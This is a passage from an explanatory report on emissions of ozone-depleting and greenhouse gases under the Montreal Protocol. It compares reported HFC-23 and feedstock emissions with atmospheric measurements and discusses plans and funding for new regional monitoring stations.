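| CFC-113a | Made from CFC-113 on the way to HFC-134a; also a raw material for newer refrigerants |
| CFC-114a | The next step on the same route to HFC-134a |
| CFC-115 | Unwanted by-product of HFC-125 |
| CFC-13 | Not established |
| CFC-112a | Not established |

The letter "a" in a compound's name means that it has the same atoms as the compound without the "a", arranged differently. Reimann and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of CFC-113 production in 2023 went to make HFC-134a by this route. They estimate CFC-115 emissions at 0.8 per cent of HFC-125 production by weight. Old equipment is unlikely to explain the emissions, because the amount of these gases still held in it should be negligible.

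Bourguet and Lickley reached a similar conclusion from production data and air measurements in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*. Missing reports would be more serious than leaks, unless the governments concerned regard these CFCs as chemical intermediates that they do not have to report.

Scientists have measured CFC-13 and CFC-112a in the atmosphere but have not identified an industrial process that convincingly explains the emissions. The lack of an explanation is not evidence of a violation, but nobody can rule one out.

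### HCFC-123, HCFC-124 and a leak of one per cent

Factories make over 90 per cent of the refrigerant HFC-125 from perchloroethylene by replacing chlorine atoms with fluorine one at a time. The molecule becomes HCFC-123, then HCFC-124, then HFC-125.

HCFC-124 emissions fell from 7,100 tonnes in 2003 to 2,500 in 2019, as one would expect during a phase-out, then rose to 3,300 in 2023. Those figures come from AGAGE's measurements. NOAA's show a smaller rise, from 2,400 tonnes in 2018 to 2,800. Western and colleagues tested whether leaks from HFC-125 plants could explain the rise. They calculated each year's emissions as:

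HCFC-124 emissions = leakage rate × HFC-125 production + losses from making HCFC-124 products + leakage from the bank

They took HFC-125 production from an earlier estimate and, as in the bank studies by Lickley's group, tried a million combinations of the uncertain values. The combinations that best matched the air measurements had a leakage rate of 1.0 ± 0.2 per cent of HFC-125 production by weight. At that rate, leaks from HFC-125 plants grew from 500 tonnes in 2005 to 2,800 in 2023, while emissions from the bank shrank from 5,600 tonnes to 400. The total for 2023 is 3,200 tonnes, close to the measured 3,300.

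The close match shows that the explanation is possible but does not confirm it, because the model assumes that HFC-125 plants are the only unreported source and that their leakage rate is constant. Published estimates of the rate do little to settle the question. One industry estimate, 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, is far too low to produce these emissions, while a later estimate for feedstock in general is 1.5 to 6.1 per cent.

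The researchers also checked whether HCFC-124 could be escaping as an impurity in finished refrigerant. Air conditioners had leaked at several monitoring stations, and the instruments there had measured the escaped refrigerant. It contained at most 0.046 per cent as much HCFC-124 as HFC-125. At that ratio, the world's HFC-125 emissions would be accompanied by only about 50 tonnes of HCFC-124 a year.

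The regional results give the theory less support. In eastern China, emissions were highest in areas with HFC-125 factories, but many other chemical plants operate there too. Emissions from the region have fluctuated around 450 tonnes a year since about 2015, so they cannot explain a global rise that began in 2019. US emissions fell to 260 tonnes in 2023, and western Europe's were about 20. Even with Japan and the Koreas, these regions account for less than a third of the world total. The growth must have come from elsewhere, perhaps including other parts of China.

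HCFC-123 emissions are harder to explain. They reached 5,000 tonnes in 2023, equivalent to about 2 per cent of HFC-125 production. HCFC-123 should leak less than HCFC-124, because it forms earlier in the process and the plant consumes nearly all of it. Western and colleagues therefore think it has another substantial source. Old chillers are one candidate, but by one estimate they held 13,000 to 15,000 tonnes in 2006, enough for at most three years of emissions at the 2023 rate.

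### Why these emissions can be lawful

The Protocol excludes feedstock from its production limits and does not limit how much of it a factory may lose. In 1992 the parties decided that "insignificant quantities" formed by accident or released during manufacture do not count as controlled substances, but they did not say how much is insignificant. They have urged governments to minimise such losses.

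A factory could therefore lose 360 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride from every 10,000 it makes for feedstock without putting its government over any limit. A dealer who sold the same 360 tonnes as a cleaning solvent would be taking part in a banned trade, even though the gas in the air would be identical.

When the parties exempted feedstock, they expected the losses to be small. In the 1990s the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that well-managed plants lost about 0.5 per cent of production. It also expected feedstock emissions to decline, because carbon tetrachloride was mainly used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out. Both expectations were wrong. Reported feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Reimann and colleagues. Manufacturers now need carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins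 (HFOs), the refrigerants replacing HFCs, and they need HCFC-142b to make a plastic used in electric car batteries.

### Leakage and the recovery of the ozone layer

Feedstock leakage is currently estimated at 3.6 per cent of production for most gases: 2.5 per cent during manufacture, 0.5 per cent in distribution and 0.6 per cent in use. For carbon tetrachloride the estimate is 4.3 per cent. The general figure is fairly well supported, because a calculation from industrial data falls within the 2 to 4 per cent that scientists had inferred from atmospheric measurements. The carbon tetrachloride figure is weaker. Experts raised it partly to close the gap with the measurements, so it is not independent evidence that leakage explains the gap.

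Reimann and colleagues calculated when stratospheric chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 levels, a common benchmark for recovery.

| Feedstock leakage from 2024 | Return to 1980 level | Emissions in 2050 (tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 2073 (2072–2077) | 63,000 |
| 0.5% for most gases | 2066 | 30,000 |
| None | 2065 | 15,000 |

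At current rates, leakage would delay recovery by about seven years (range 6 to 11) compared with the rates that experts assumed in the 1990s. Carbon tetrachloride contributes most to this delay. Cutting leakage from 0.5 per cent to zero would bring recovery forward by only one more year, so the original exemption would have done little harm if plants had performed as expected.

*Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), a comment on an industry website, points out that the main scenario assumes no improvement in leakage rates before 2100, which is a good reason not to treat 2073 as a forecast. But the scenario also assumes that production of most feedstocks stops growing after 2034. If production of all feedstocks kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years.

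Between the 2006 and 2022 assessments, the projected return to the 1980 level moved from 2049 to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* cites researchers who attribute the delay partly to emissions of lawfully made gases, including those used as feedstock and those leaking from old equipment, and partly to changes in the models.

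### The feedstock talks of 2025

In UNEP's *Decision XXXIV/5*, the parties had already asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to identify which chemical processes release substantial amounts of controlled substances, how plants can limit the releases, and what experts still don't understand about the sources.

In Nairobi in November 2025, governments considered a further decision on feedstock. Besides the complaints about paperwork, some delegates argued that emissions data belonged under the UN climate convention, and others disputed that feedstock was causing the higher emissions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, negotiators provisionally agreed to ask the Panel for an update in 2027. They could not agree to ask how feedstock emissions might affect the ozone layer in future. Some questioned the need for a decision, since the expert panels were already working on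 the subject. Others replied that the panels had said they would welcome guidance.

Halon 1301, the raw material for fipronil, caused a separate dispute. The sponsors wanted to invite governments to submit production information and any emissions data they had. When others objected to singling out one gas, the sponsors offered to refer instead to feedstocks with exceptionally high leakage rates. Delegates rejected that wording too, and the parties postponed the decision.

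One estimate puts halon 1301 losses at 26 per cent of production. Reimann and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive and used 3.6 per cent, but calculated that the higher rate would delay the ozone layer's recovery by another four years. Companies in the European Union already have to report their feedstock emissions to regulators. Similar figures from the other countries that make halon 1301 would help settle which rate is right.

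## HFC-23: reported destruction against measured emissions

Analysts can compare reported emissions with air measurements more directly for HFC-23 than for the other gases. Governments report how much HFC-23 their factories emit, so analysts do not have to estimate how fast foam or refrigerators leak. For 2023, the parties reported emissions of 959 tonnes, but air measurements indicate about 14,000 tonnes.

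### From chloroform to the incinerator

Factories make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces chlorine atoms with fluorine one at a time. Operators try to remove the HCFC-22 as soon as it forms, but some stays in the reactor long enough to lose its last chlorine atom and become HFC-23:

CHCl₃ (chloroform) → CHCl₂F (HCFC-21) → CHClF₂ (HCFC-22) → CHF₃ (HFC-23)

According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, plants typically generate 10 to 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as a by-product for every tonne of HCFC-22 they make, and sometimes 40. Careful operation can reduce the amount but not eliminate it. Factories made about 1.18 million tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2023, mostly as raw material for Teflon and similar plastics, so plants keep generating HFC-23 even as air conditioners stop using HCFC-22.

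Plants separate HFC-23 from HCFC-22 by distillation. They sell a little of the HFC-23, for example as a refrigerant for very cold freezers, and burn most of the rest. Indian producers hold the gas at 1,100°C for at least two seconds. A good incinerator destroys more than 99.99 per cent of the HFC-23 that enters it, so most emissions come from leaks upstream or from periods when the incinerator is off. During those periods, the plant has to store the HFC-23, release it into the air or stop making HCFC-22.

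The treaty does not define destruction "to the extent practicable". Projects that the Multilateral Fund pays for must keep HFC-23 emissions to 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production by weight, and the United States has applied a similar limit since October 2022.

### Carbon credits for burning a waste gas

From 2006, factories in developing countries could earn money by destroying HFC-23 under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the UN climate regime. They received one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the air, and sold the credits to buyers in rich countries. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) counts 19 HFC-23 projects, 11 in China and five in India. By 2010 they made up 2.5 per cent of the projects that had earned credits but had received more than half of all credits.

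Michael Wara, a law professor at Stanford, calculated in 2007 that the credits for destroying HFC-23 would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while the destruction cost about €100 million. Factories were earning almost twice as much from the credits as from HCFC-22, which gave them a reason to make more of the waste gas. Two plants generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, then more when they could. Another stopped making HCFC-22 until it could claim credits again.

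In 2011 the scheme's administrators cut the limit on creditable HFC-23 from 3 to 1 per cent of HCFC-22 production. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting the credits in April 2013, and their price collapsed. Many companies threatened to vent HFC-23. Indian producers could legally do so until October 2016, when their government ordered them to burn it.

The scheme wasted money, but it did reduce emissions. Stanley and colleagues cite estimates, based on air measurements, that emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, then rose to 14,500 in 2014 as the payments ended. They had expected the 2014 figure to be 6,300 tonnes higher, because they assumed that plants stopped destroying HFC-23 when the credits ended. Some plants therefore probably kept running their incinerators without payment.

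### The missing 87 per cent

In 2013, China promised the Multilateral Fund that it would try to limit by-products from its HCFC plants, and companies built 13 new destruction facilities. The government reported eliminating 45 per cent of the HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016, 98 per cent in 2017 and 99.8 per cent in 2018.

Stanley and colleagues calculated that these measures and India's order should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. Emissions fell by about 11 per cent between 2014 and 2016, but HCFC-22 production also fell, by 6 per cent. Emissions then rose to 15,900 tonnes in 2018, a record at the time. China and India had reported reductions totalling 17,100 tonnes in 2017, but the air measurements implied that all developing countries together had prevented only 4,700 tonnes.

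Later measurements put the peak in 2019, at 17,300 ± 800 tonnes. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) reports that global emissions had fallen to about 14,000 tonnes by 2023. Most of that decline came from eastern China, where emissions fell from 8,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 ± 700 in 2023. The region still accounted for about 40 per cent of the world total.

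Eastern China emitted 5,800 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2015 and an average of 5,100 tonnes a year in 2021–2023. If plants had gone from destroying less than half of their HFC-23 to destroying nearly all of it, emissions would have fallen much further, even allowing for growth in HCFC-22 production.

### The national entries

The table gives the emissions that parties reported under the ozone treaty, in tonnes. A dash means that the party did not report.

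| Party | Facilities, 2023 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 1,090 | 637 | 902 | 938 |
| United States | 10 | – | – | 43.5 | 56.7 |
| North Korea | 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| European Union | 4 | 17.7 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Mexico | 1 | 128.5 | 31.9 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Argentina | 1 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 4 | 8.6 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| India | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
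| Russia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| South Korea | 1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,287** | **696** | **959** | **1,003** |

China accounts for 94 per cent of the 2023 total, but its entry is still far too low. The eastern provinces alone emitted about six times what the government reported for the whole country. *Emissions of the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23 suggest significant under-reporting* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2025) repeated the estimate with three inversion systems and found emissions four to six times the reported figure. All three used readings from Gosan, the South Korean station, so an error in those readings could affect all three results. But Montzka and colleagues cite a separate estimate from a station in Guangzhou, in southern China, that put eastern China's emissions at 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year in 2021–2022.

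China's reports have also become less implausible. For 2020 it reported HFC-23 emissions of 48 tonnes from 19 facilities. In 2021 the environment ministry started sending experts to check every HCFC-22 producer, and reported emissions rose to 1,090 tonnes. Measured emissions from eastern China fell that year, so the reported increase probably came from better accounting.

India's reports of zero emissions are harder to judge because no monitoring station covers its plants well enough. Its producers calculate emissions by adding the amount of HFC-23 they send to the incinerator to the change in their stocks. This sum measures the HFC-23 a plant captured, so it omits any gas that leaks before reaching the flow meter or storage tank.

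Russia reported zero HFC-23 emissions for 2021 under the ozone treaty and about 1,100 tonnes under the climate convention. The larger figure may include gas that its plants later destroyed. Mexico and Argentina reported steep falls in emissions after the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay for independently verified controls at their plants.

A reported zero can be roughly right even where instruments detect HFC-23. South Korea's measured emissions were 230 ± 20 tonnes in 2023. Its climate report for 2022 lists 184 tonnes from refrigeration, fire protection and electronics. Emissions from these uses do not belong in the table, and they may explain most of what the instruments detected.

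### How much did the plants destroy?

Parties reported that their plants generated 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. If 959 tonnes escaped, the plants kept 96 per cent out of the air. (They burned most of it, but companies also captured some to use or sell.)

Calculating the same share from air measurements requires first subtracting emissions from other sources. The Panel estimates these at 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year, and chemical reactions in the atmosphere may add about 200. That leaves 11,300 to 13,500 of the 14,000 tonnes to attribute to HCFC and HFC plants.

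| HFC-23 in 2023 (tonnes) | From reports | From air measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 24,376 | 24,376 (assumed) |
| Emitted by HCFC and HFC plants | 959 | 11,300–13,500 |
| Destroyed or captured | 23,417 | 10,900–13,100 |
| Share destroyed or captured | 96% | 45–54% |

Allowing for an error of 1,000 tonnes in the measured total widens the last range to about 40–58 per cent. If plants reported all the gas they generated, they prevented the emission of roughly half of it.

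Reported generation may be too low, because some countries that make HCFC-22 do not report it. If the plants did destroy or capture 23,417 tonnes of HFC-23, they would have generated between 34,700 and 36,900 tonnes. That is about 3 per cent of HCFC-22 production, compared with the reported 2.1 per cent, and it is at the top of the usual range but entirely possible. Governments would then have reported destruction correctly but missed about a third of the gas that formed. Their emission figures would be equally wrong in either case.

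### Testing the other explanations

Measurement error is too small to explain the gap. The SCISAT satellite measured an average rise in HFC-23 concentration of 1.03 ppt a year between 2012 and 2024, and ground stations measured 1.07 ppt. Montzka and colleagues also report that measured and expected emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year between 1995 and 2014, so a fault in the method could explain the gap only if it appeared suddenly in 2015.

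Some newer refrigerants break down in the air into a compound that sunlight can turn into HFC-23. In 2025 two laboratories using different methods found that this happens to about 0.17 per cent of the compound's molecules at the wavelength they tested. The resulting upper limit on HFC-23 formed this way is 215 tonnes a year, half the previous limit.

Teflon factories are a more plausible source. They heat HCFC-22 to produce the chemicals Teflon is made from, and this also forms a little HFC-23. At the Panel's rates of 0.04 to 0.15 per cent of the HCFC-22 used, the factories would generate 380 to 1,440 tonnes of HFC-23 a year before any destruction. The data behind these rates are poor, but the true rate would have to be about 1 per cent, seven times the higher figure, to produce 10,000 tonnes.

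HFC-23 can also leave an HCFC-22 plant dissolved in hydrochloric acid that the plant sells. The gas then escapes from a storage tank or a metal-cleaning bath, perhaps far from the factory. The Panel calculates emissions of about 700 tonnes a year if the acid contains 0.02 per cent HFC-23 and nobody treats it. Some acid products have contained 0.04 per cent, which would double that figure.

The table adds up these sources, first with the Panel's estimates and then with deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

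| Source | Panel's estimate (tonnes a year) | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Teflon and related plastics | 100–1,000 | 1,440, with no destruction |
| Acid and other waste from HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 | 1,400, from acid at 0.04% |
| Refrigeration, fire protection and electronics | 280–300 | 2,200, if all the gas consumed in 2024 escaped that year |
| Other industrial sources | 130–220 | 220 |
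| Formation in the atmosphere | Up to about 200 | 215 |
| **Total** | **About 500–2,700** | **About 5,500** |

Even the pessimistic total, with the 1,000 tonnes that parties reported, leaves about 7,500 tonnes unexplained. The Panel's own estimate for all known sources is 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes, which includes reported emissions but not formation in the atmosphere.

Secret HCFC-22 factories could produce HFC-23 that nobody reports. The Environmental Investigation Agency lists several illegal producers in China since 2013, some of which turned the HCFC-22 into other chemicals on the same site, so it never reached the market. But even at a generation rate of 4 per cent, 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 would require 250,000 tonnes of undeclared HCFC-22, over a fifth of reported world production. The authorities confiscated just over 12 tonnes in two cases in 2020. Illegal production may contribute but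 is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Venting that nobody records

The timing suggests that known plants destroyed less HFC-23 than their governments reported. The gap between measured emissions and those expected from reported destruction grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15,000 tonnes within five years. Over the same period, developing countries reported that their annual destruction had risen by more than 15,000 tonnes. The Panel found no significant new source that started after 2015. Since 2019 the gap has narrowed a little while reported destruction has continued to rise, which suggests that some of the additional destruction is real.

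Plant operators could have reported less HFC-23 than they emitted without lying. The Panel describes a plant that tests its main vent four times a year. If the HFC-23 happens to be going to the incinerator during each test, the operator can report zero emissions, even if the plant vented HFC-23 on other days. Another operator may monitor only the outlets named in its permit, or count concentrations below the detection limit as zero.

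Under rules that took effect in March 2026, Chinese plants must estimate how much HFC-23 they generate, from regular samples or from the chloroform they consume. They then subtract what they burned, sold, converted or stored, and report the remainder as emissions. This is better than testing a vent occasionally, but a small error in the estimate can greatly change the reported emissions. China generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023, so a 5 per cent error would change the remainder by 960 tonnes, more than the country's entire reported emissions. But the error would have to be about 25 per cent to account for the discrepancy in eastern China.

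The location of much of the venting is unknown. Subtracting the estimated emissions from eastern China and the smaller regions leaves about 7,900 tonnes. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States, which have no recent estimates from air measurements, reported generating a combined 1,700 tonnes or so. Even if they vented all of it and other sources emitted 2,700 tonnes, roughly 3,500 tonnes would have to come mainly from parts of China beyond Gosan's range, or from HFC-23 that nobody reported generating.

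### A test at a Dutch factory

In the summer of 2022, researchers measured HFC-23 emissions from a factory with a working incinerator in Dordrecht, in the Netherlands. The chemical company Chemours makes HCFC-22 there and turns it into Teflon. *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* (Rust, Vollmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

For seven weeks the team released HFC-161, a gas almost absent from the atmosphere, at known rates beside the factory. Instruments on a tall tower 22 kilometres away measured it along with the factory's own gases, and the team calculated the factory's HFC-23 emissions from the ratio of HFC-23 to HFC-161.

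The site's HFC-23 emissions were 0.19 per cent of its HCFC-22 production (range 0.13 to 0.24). If it generated HFC-23 at the normal rate of 1 to 3 per cent of production, it kept 81 to 94 per cent of the gas out of the air. The incinerator worked, but emissions exceeded the 0.1 per cent limit that the Multilateral Fund sets for its projects.

The company's reports were less accurate. The measurements implied annual emissions of 47 tonnes (36 to 55), while Chemours had reported 17.4 tonnes to the Dutch authorities for 2021 and 10.4 for 2022. The Dutch figure reported under the ozone treaty for 2022 was zero. Part of the difference may arise because the experiment covered the whole site, while the treaty's figure covers only HCFC and HFC production. But the researchers left out periods when the destruction equipment failed, so the true total was probably higher. The company says it installed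 a new system at the end of 2023 that prevents emissions during such failures.

The study sampled only one cooperative factory for seven weeks, and the University of Bristol's *Pioneering study shows effective regulation and monitoring is key to tackling emissions* reports that the researchers want independent audits of other plants. The result is still a useful benchmark. If every HCFC-22 plant performed as well as Dordrecht, world emissions would be about 2,200 tonnes a year, which is some 84 per cent below the measured level but more than twice the 959 tonnes that the parties reported.

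## Regions the stations cannot see and plans to cover them

No station can check India's reports of zero HFC-23 emissions, and the network has many other gaps. In 2020 the Ozone Research Managers, a forum of atmospheric scientists who advise the parties, described coverage as "largely absent" in eastern Europe, western, southern and central Asia, South America, Australia and New Zealand, most of Africa, large parts of South-East Asia and portions of North America. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) showed delegates the same list four years later.

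### Why western Europe is covered and India is not

A station has a useful range of about 1,000 kilometres. A circle with that radius has an area of 3.1 million square kilometres, slightly less than India's and less than a fifth of Russia's.

Western Europe is compact, and researchers there can combine readings from as many as eleven stations. East Asia has fewer stations, but those at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are often downwind of eastern China, and both countries had the money and scientists to run them. Western China is out of their range.

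Several of the oldest stations are poorly placed for tracing emissions because their founders chose sites that receive clean air from the ocean. Barbados, American Samoa and Cape Grim are good places to measure the global background, but little industry is upwind of them. Australia is on the list of gaps even though it has Cape Grim.

Elsewhere the main obstacle is probably cost, along with a shortage of specialists. AGAGE has a station in Rwanda, and Bangladesh has some experience from a monitoring site on Bhola Island. But nothing in Africa, South America, the Middle East or southern Asia matches Gosan's long record of polluted air from eastern China.

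### What satellites can and cannot measure

Satellites can pass over any country without its permission. Dulguerov and colleagues explain that satellites measure ozone over nearly the whole globe, and that scientists use more stable instruments on the ground to keep the satellite data accurate. Satellites are much less useful for monitoring the gases that the treaty controls.

SCISAT, the satellite that confirmed the growth of HFC-23, observes the sun through the edge of the atmosphere about 30 times a day, at sunrise and sunset. Each gas absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so the light missing at those wavelengths shows how much of the gas the beam passed through. The beam crosses hundreds of kilometres of air, and SCISAT gets few usable readings from the lowest five kilometres. Its measurements are good enough to track a global trend but poorly suited to detecting a factory's plume,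 which is usually in the lowest one or two kilometres.

Other satellites look straight down, and the plume is only a small part of the air they measure. In the earlier example, an industrial region added 8.4 ppt of CFC-11 to the air. If that pollution filled the lowest kilometre, which holds about 11 per cent of the atmosphere, it would raise the average for the whole column by 0.9 ppt, or 0.4 per cent. A ground station would measure the full 8.4 ppt. Infrared instruments are also least sensitive near the ground, where the air is almost as warm as the surface beneath it. Researchers therefore cannot yet use satellites to estimate a country's emissions of these gases.

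### Choosing a site before building anything

The Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advise the treaty's voluntary research fund, has proposed places for new stations. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026), the committee started with maps Luke Western had prepared of where countries consume HCFCs, and got similar results with other gases. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist, added winds 50 metres above the ground. The committee then drew circles of 500 and 1,000 kilometres around possible sites to see which areas a station at each site could sample.

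These maps show where people are likely to use refrigerants and let them leak. They are less suited to finding chemical plants, because consumption figures leave out feedstock and the maps cannot include undeclared factories.

Researchers next test the proposed station with an observing system simulation experiment. They typically assume a set of emissions, use archived winds to calculate what the station would have measured, and check how well an inversion recovers the emissions they started with. In the earlier two-region example, the estimate for the south remained uncertain by 3,000 tonnes because no southern air reached the station. Suppose a new station would record an extra 0.5 ppt for every thousand tonnes a year that the south emits, with an error of 1 ppt in each reading. After k independent readings, the uncertainty σ, in thousands of tonnes, would be given by:

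1/σ² = 1/3² + k × 0.5²/1²

One reading would reduce the uncertainty to about 1,700 tonnes, and ten would reduce it to about 600. Researchers can calculate these figures in advance because the formula does not depend on the measured values. The figures are optimistic, though, because errors in the transport model can affect many readings in the same way.

They also have to simulate every season. One of the committee's examples is a point on the coast of central Viet Nam, with an inlet 20 metres above the ground. In winter the north-east monsoon brings air there from southern China, and in summer the wind comes mostly from the south-west. Guangzhou is about 900 kilometres away, so a station there on the Vietnamese coast might detect some of the Chinese HFC-23 that is beyond Gosan's range. The change of wind helps researchers separate the sources, but they need several years of data to use it.

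### Ten locations, five of them first

| Region | Countries suggested | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Asia | India or Bangladesh | Yes |
| South-East Asia | Viet Nam | Yes |
| Southern Africa | Botswana or South Africa | Yes |
| Middle East | Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Central and southern South America | Brazil or Argentina | Yes |
| North Africa | Algeria | Not yet |
| West Africa | Nigeria | Not yet |
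| North America | Mexico | Not yet |
| Northern South America | Ecuador | Not yet |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Not yet |

The list includes Argentina, India, Mexico and Russia, whose HFC-23 emissions nobody has recently estimated from air measurements.

The committee's maps show that ten stations would fill most of the large gaps, but Central Asia, Australia and New Zealand would get no new station. Circles with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around the ten stations would cover 31 million square kilometres, about a fifth of the world's land even if none of that area were sea. In July 2026 Canada asked what would happen to the remaining gaps, and Mexico asked whether the committee would go beyond the five priority regions, since Mexico already had infrastructure to offer.

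### From flasks to a permanent instrument

If the simulation looks promising, staff collect air in flasks twice a week for six months, for a total of about 60 samples. This survey shows whether the site works in practice and whether its air represents the region. If the site fails, the committee tries another. Otherwise, staff take a sample every two days, or about 200 a year. The 2025 plan allowed two years for this stage, but the committee now says a good site could be ready for a permanent instrument after 6 to 24 months of sampling. The instrument would make about 4,400 measurements a year. Staff could instead fill flasks daily, for about 440 samples a year.

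The table gives the main costs of a station with a permanent instrument, taken from the Ozone Secretariat's *Updates to the cost estimates associated with enhancing regional atmospheric monitoring* (2025). The totals are sums of the items shown and leave out staff, shipping, calibration and data processing.

| Item | To build or buy (US$) | To run each year (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Road or path | 5,000–170,000 | 500–2,000 |
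| Grid power and backup | 10,000–30,000 | 1,000–5,000 |
| 100-metre tower | 150,000–1,000,000 | 25,000–75,000 |
| Building | 30,000–100,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer | 400,000–500,000 | 6,000–30,000 |
| Helium | – | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **595,000–1,800,000** | **47,500–132,000** |

The tower accounts for most of the difference in cost between a cheap site and an expensive one. A 30-metre tower would cost $50,000 to $370,000, and using an existing mast could avoid that expense.

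Flasks cost less than the instrument at first. A stock of hand-filled flasks for the survey costs $19,500 to $57,600, and a pump costs $5,000 to $15,000. But laboratories charge up to $250 to analyse each sample. Over five years, daily hand-filled flasks, with the pump and analysis, would cost roughly $390,000 to $660,000, while buying and running the instrument would cost $455,000 to $675,000. For a similar sum, the instrument provides ten times as many measurements, if the site has reliable power and someone who can repair it.

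The Secretariat's cost model includes a lead scientist, a technical assistant and people to collect the samples, all of whom need training. Flasks also have to clear customs to and from a foreign laboratory, and long delays at the border would disrupt a survey that depends on two samples a week.

Each station's readings must also be on a scale comparable with AGAGE's and NOAA's. Europe has secured funding for a new calibration centre, and China is setting up another. These centres would make it easier to add stations and would reduce the networks' dependence on American laboratories.

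### The decisions of 2021 to 2025

After the discovery of the CFC-11 emissions, the Scientific Assessment Panel concluded that the existing stations were not enough to identify the sources of unexpected emissions. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIII/4* of 2021, the parties asked for options for regional monitoring, suitable locations and likely costs. Two years later, according to Dulguerov and colleagues, *Decision XXXV/14* extended this work to mapping possible stations and estimating the cost of strengthening the global network.

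In 2024, the parties first set aside money to evaluate sites. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/1* provided $400,000 for 2025 and told the Secretariat to look for places where it could use existing buildings and work with local scientists. It also stressed the importance of consulting a government before taking even exploratory measurements on its territory.

In November 2025 the parties continued the evaluation with a further $100,000 for 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), negotiators could not at first agree on how to describe the role of "interested Parties". They also disagreed over wording that would have made the money a stopgap until other funding arrived, because they expected the European Union to pay. They removed that wording and, when time ran out on the Friday evening, the whole preamble. Under the Ozone Secretariat's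 *Decision XXXVII/1*, the work goes ahead only "with the voluntary participation of and in consultation with the concerned parties".

### The Multilateral Fund's offer

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee agreed in June 2026 to set aside $9.25 million for three pilot stations, or about $3.1 million each. The money covers preparation, construction, training and up to five years of running costs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The committee added $1.8 million to keep running three other stations that the voluntary research fund is due to set up. The European Union hopes to provide €4.5 million for at least three stations, probably the same ones.

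Only developing countries in the regions the scientists identified can apply, which excludes Russia. A government must promise to make the station's data openly available, and the Fund will release each instalment only if the government has kept that promise. The draft agreement also requires the country to return the equipment if the station closes or stops making data available, or if the Executive Committee asks for it.

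The Executive Committee wants to receive proposals for preparing the pilots at its 102nd meeting. It meets about twice a year and will hold its 100th meeting in June 2027, so the 102nd should be in mid-2028. The flask survey and a second application, for construction funding, will follow. A permanent instrument paid for by the Fund is therefore unlikely to start operating before 2029 or 2030.

By July 2026, a co-chair of the Advisory Committee had held informal talks with officials and scientists from Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Viet Nam. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the Secretariat that they were interested in a station or in discussing one further. India and Saudi Arabia had not done so, and at that month's meeting in Bangkok they insisted that stations were voluntary, at the host's full discretion, and not a means of policing or enforcement, according to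 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### The deadlock in Kigali

Governments agreed in Bangkok to keep discussing a draft decision informally until they met in Kigali in November. In Kigali, they considered new stations, particularly in the global South, and how to govern and finance them, share their data and deal with liability. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties acknowledged that these issues were important but could not agree on matters such as operational arrangements for host countries. The parties adopted no decision, and the Secretariat did not name the countries that objected.

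A government that hosts a station has reason to be cautious about the data, because the readings may help outsiders expose its own companies, and under the Fund's terms it could lose the equipment if it withheld them. But if a host could hold back inconvenient readings, the station would be hardly more independent than the host's Article 7 report. A fixed delay before publication, similar to AGAGE's usual 12 to 18 months, would be a better compromise because it would give the host time to investigate.

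Liability could cover, for example, an accident on a 100-metre tower, damaged equipment, or the consequences of a false accusation based on faulty readings. The host and the agency running the project could agree on who pays for accidents and damage. Comparing the station's results with those of other laboratories would make a false accusation less likely.

A station samples air from beyond its host's borders, which raises a larger question. Iran asked in Bangkok whether countries within a proposed station's range would also have to agree to it. If they did, any country hiding emissions could block a station in a neighbouring country. No such rule applied to Gosan or Hateruma. If China could have vetoed them, scientists might never have traced the CFC-11 emissions to its eastern provinces.

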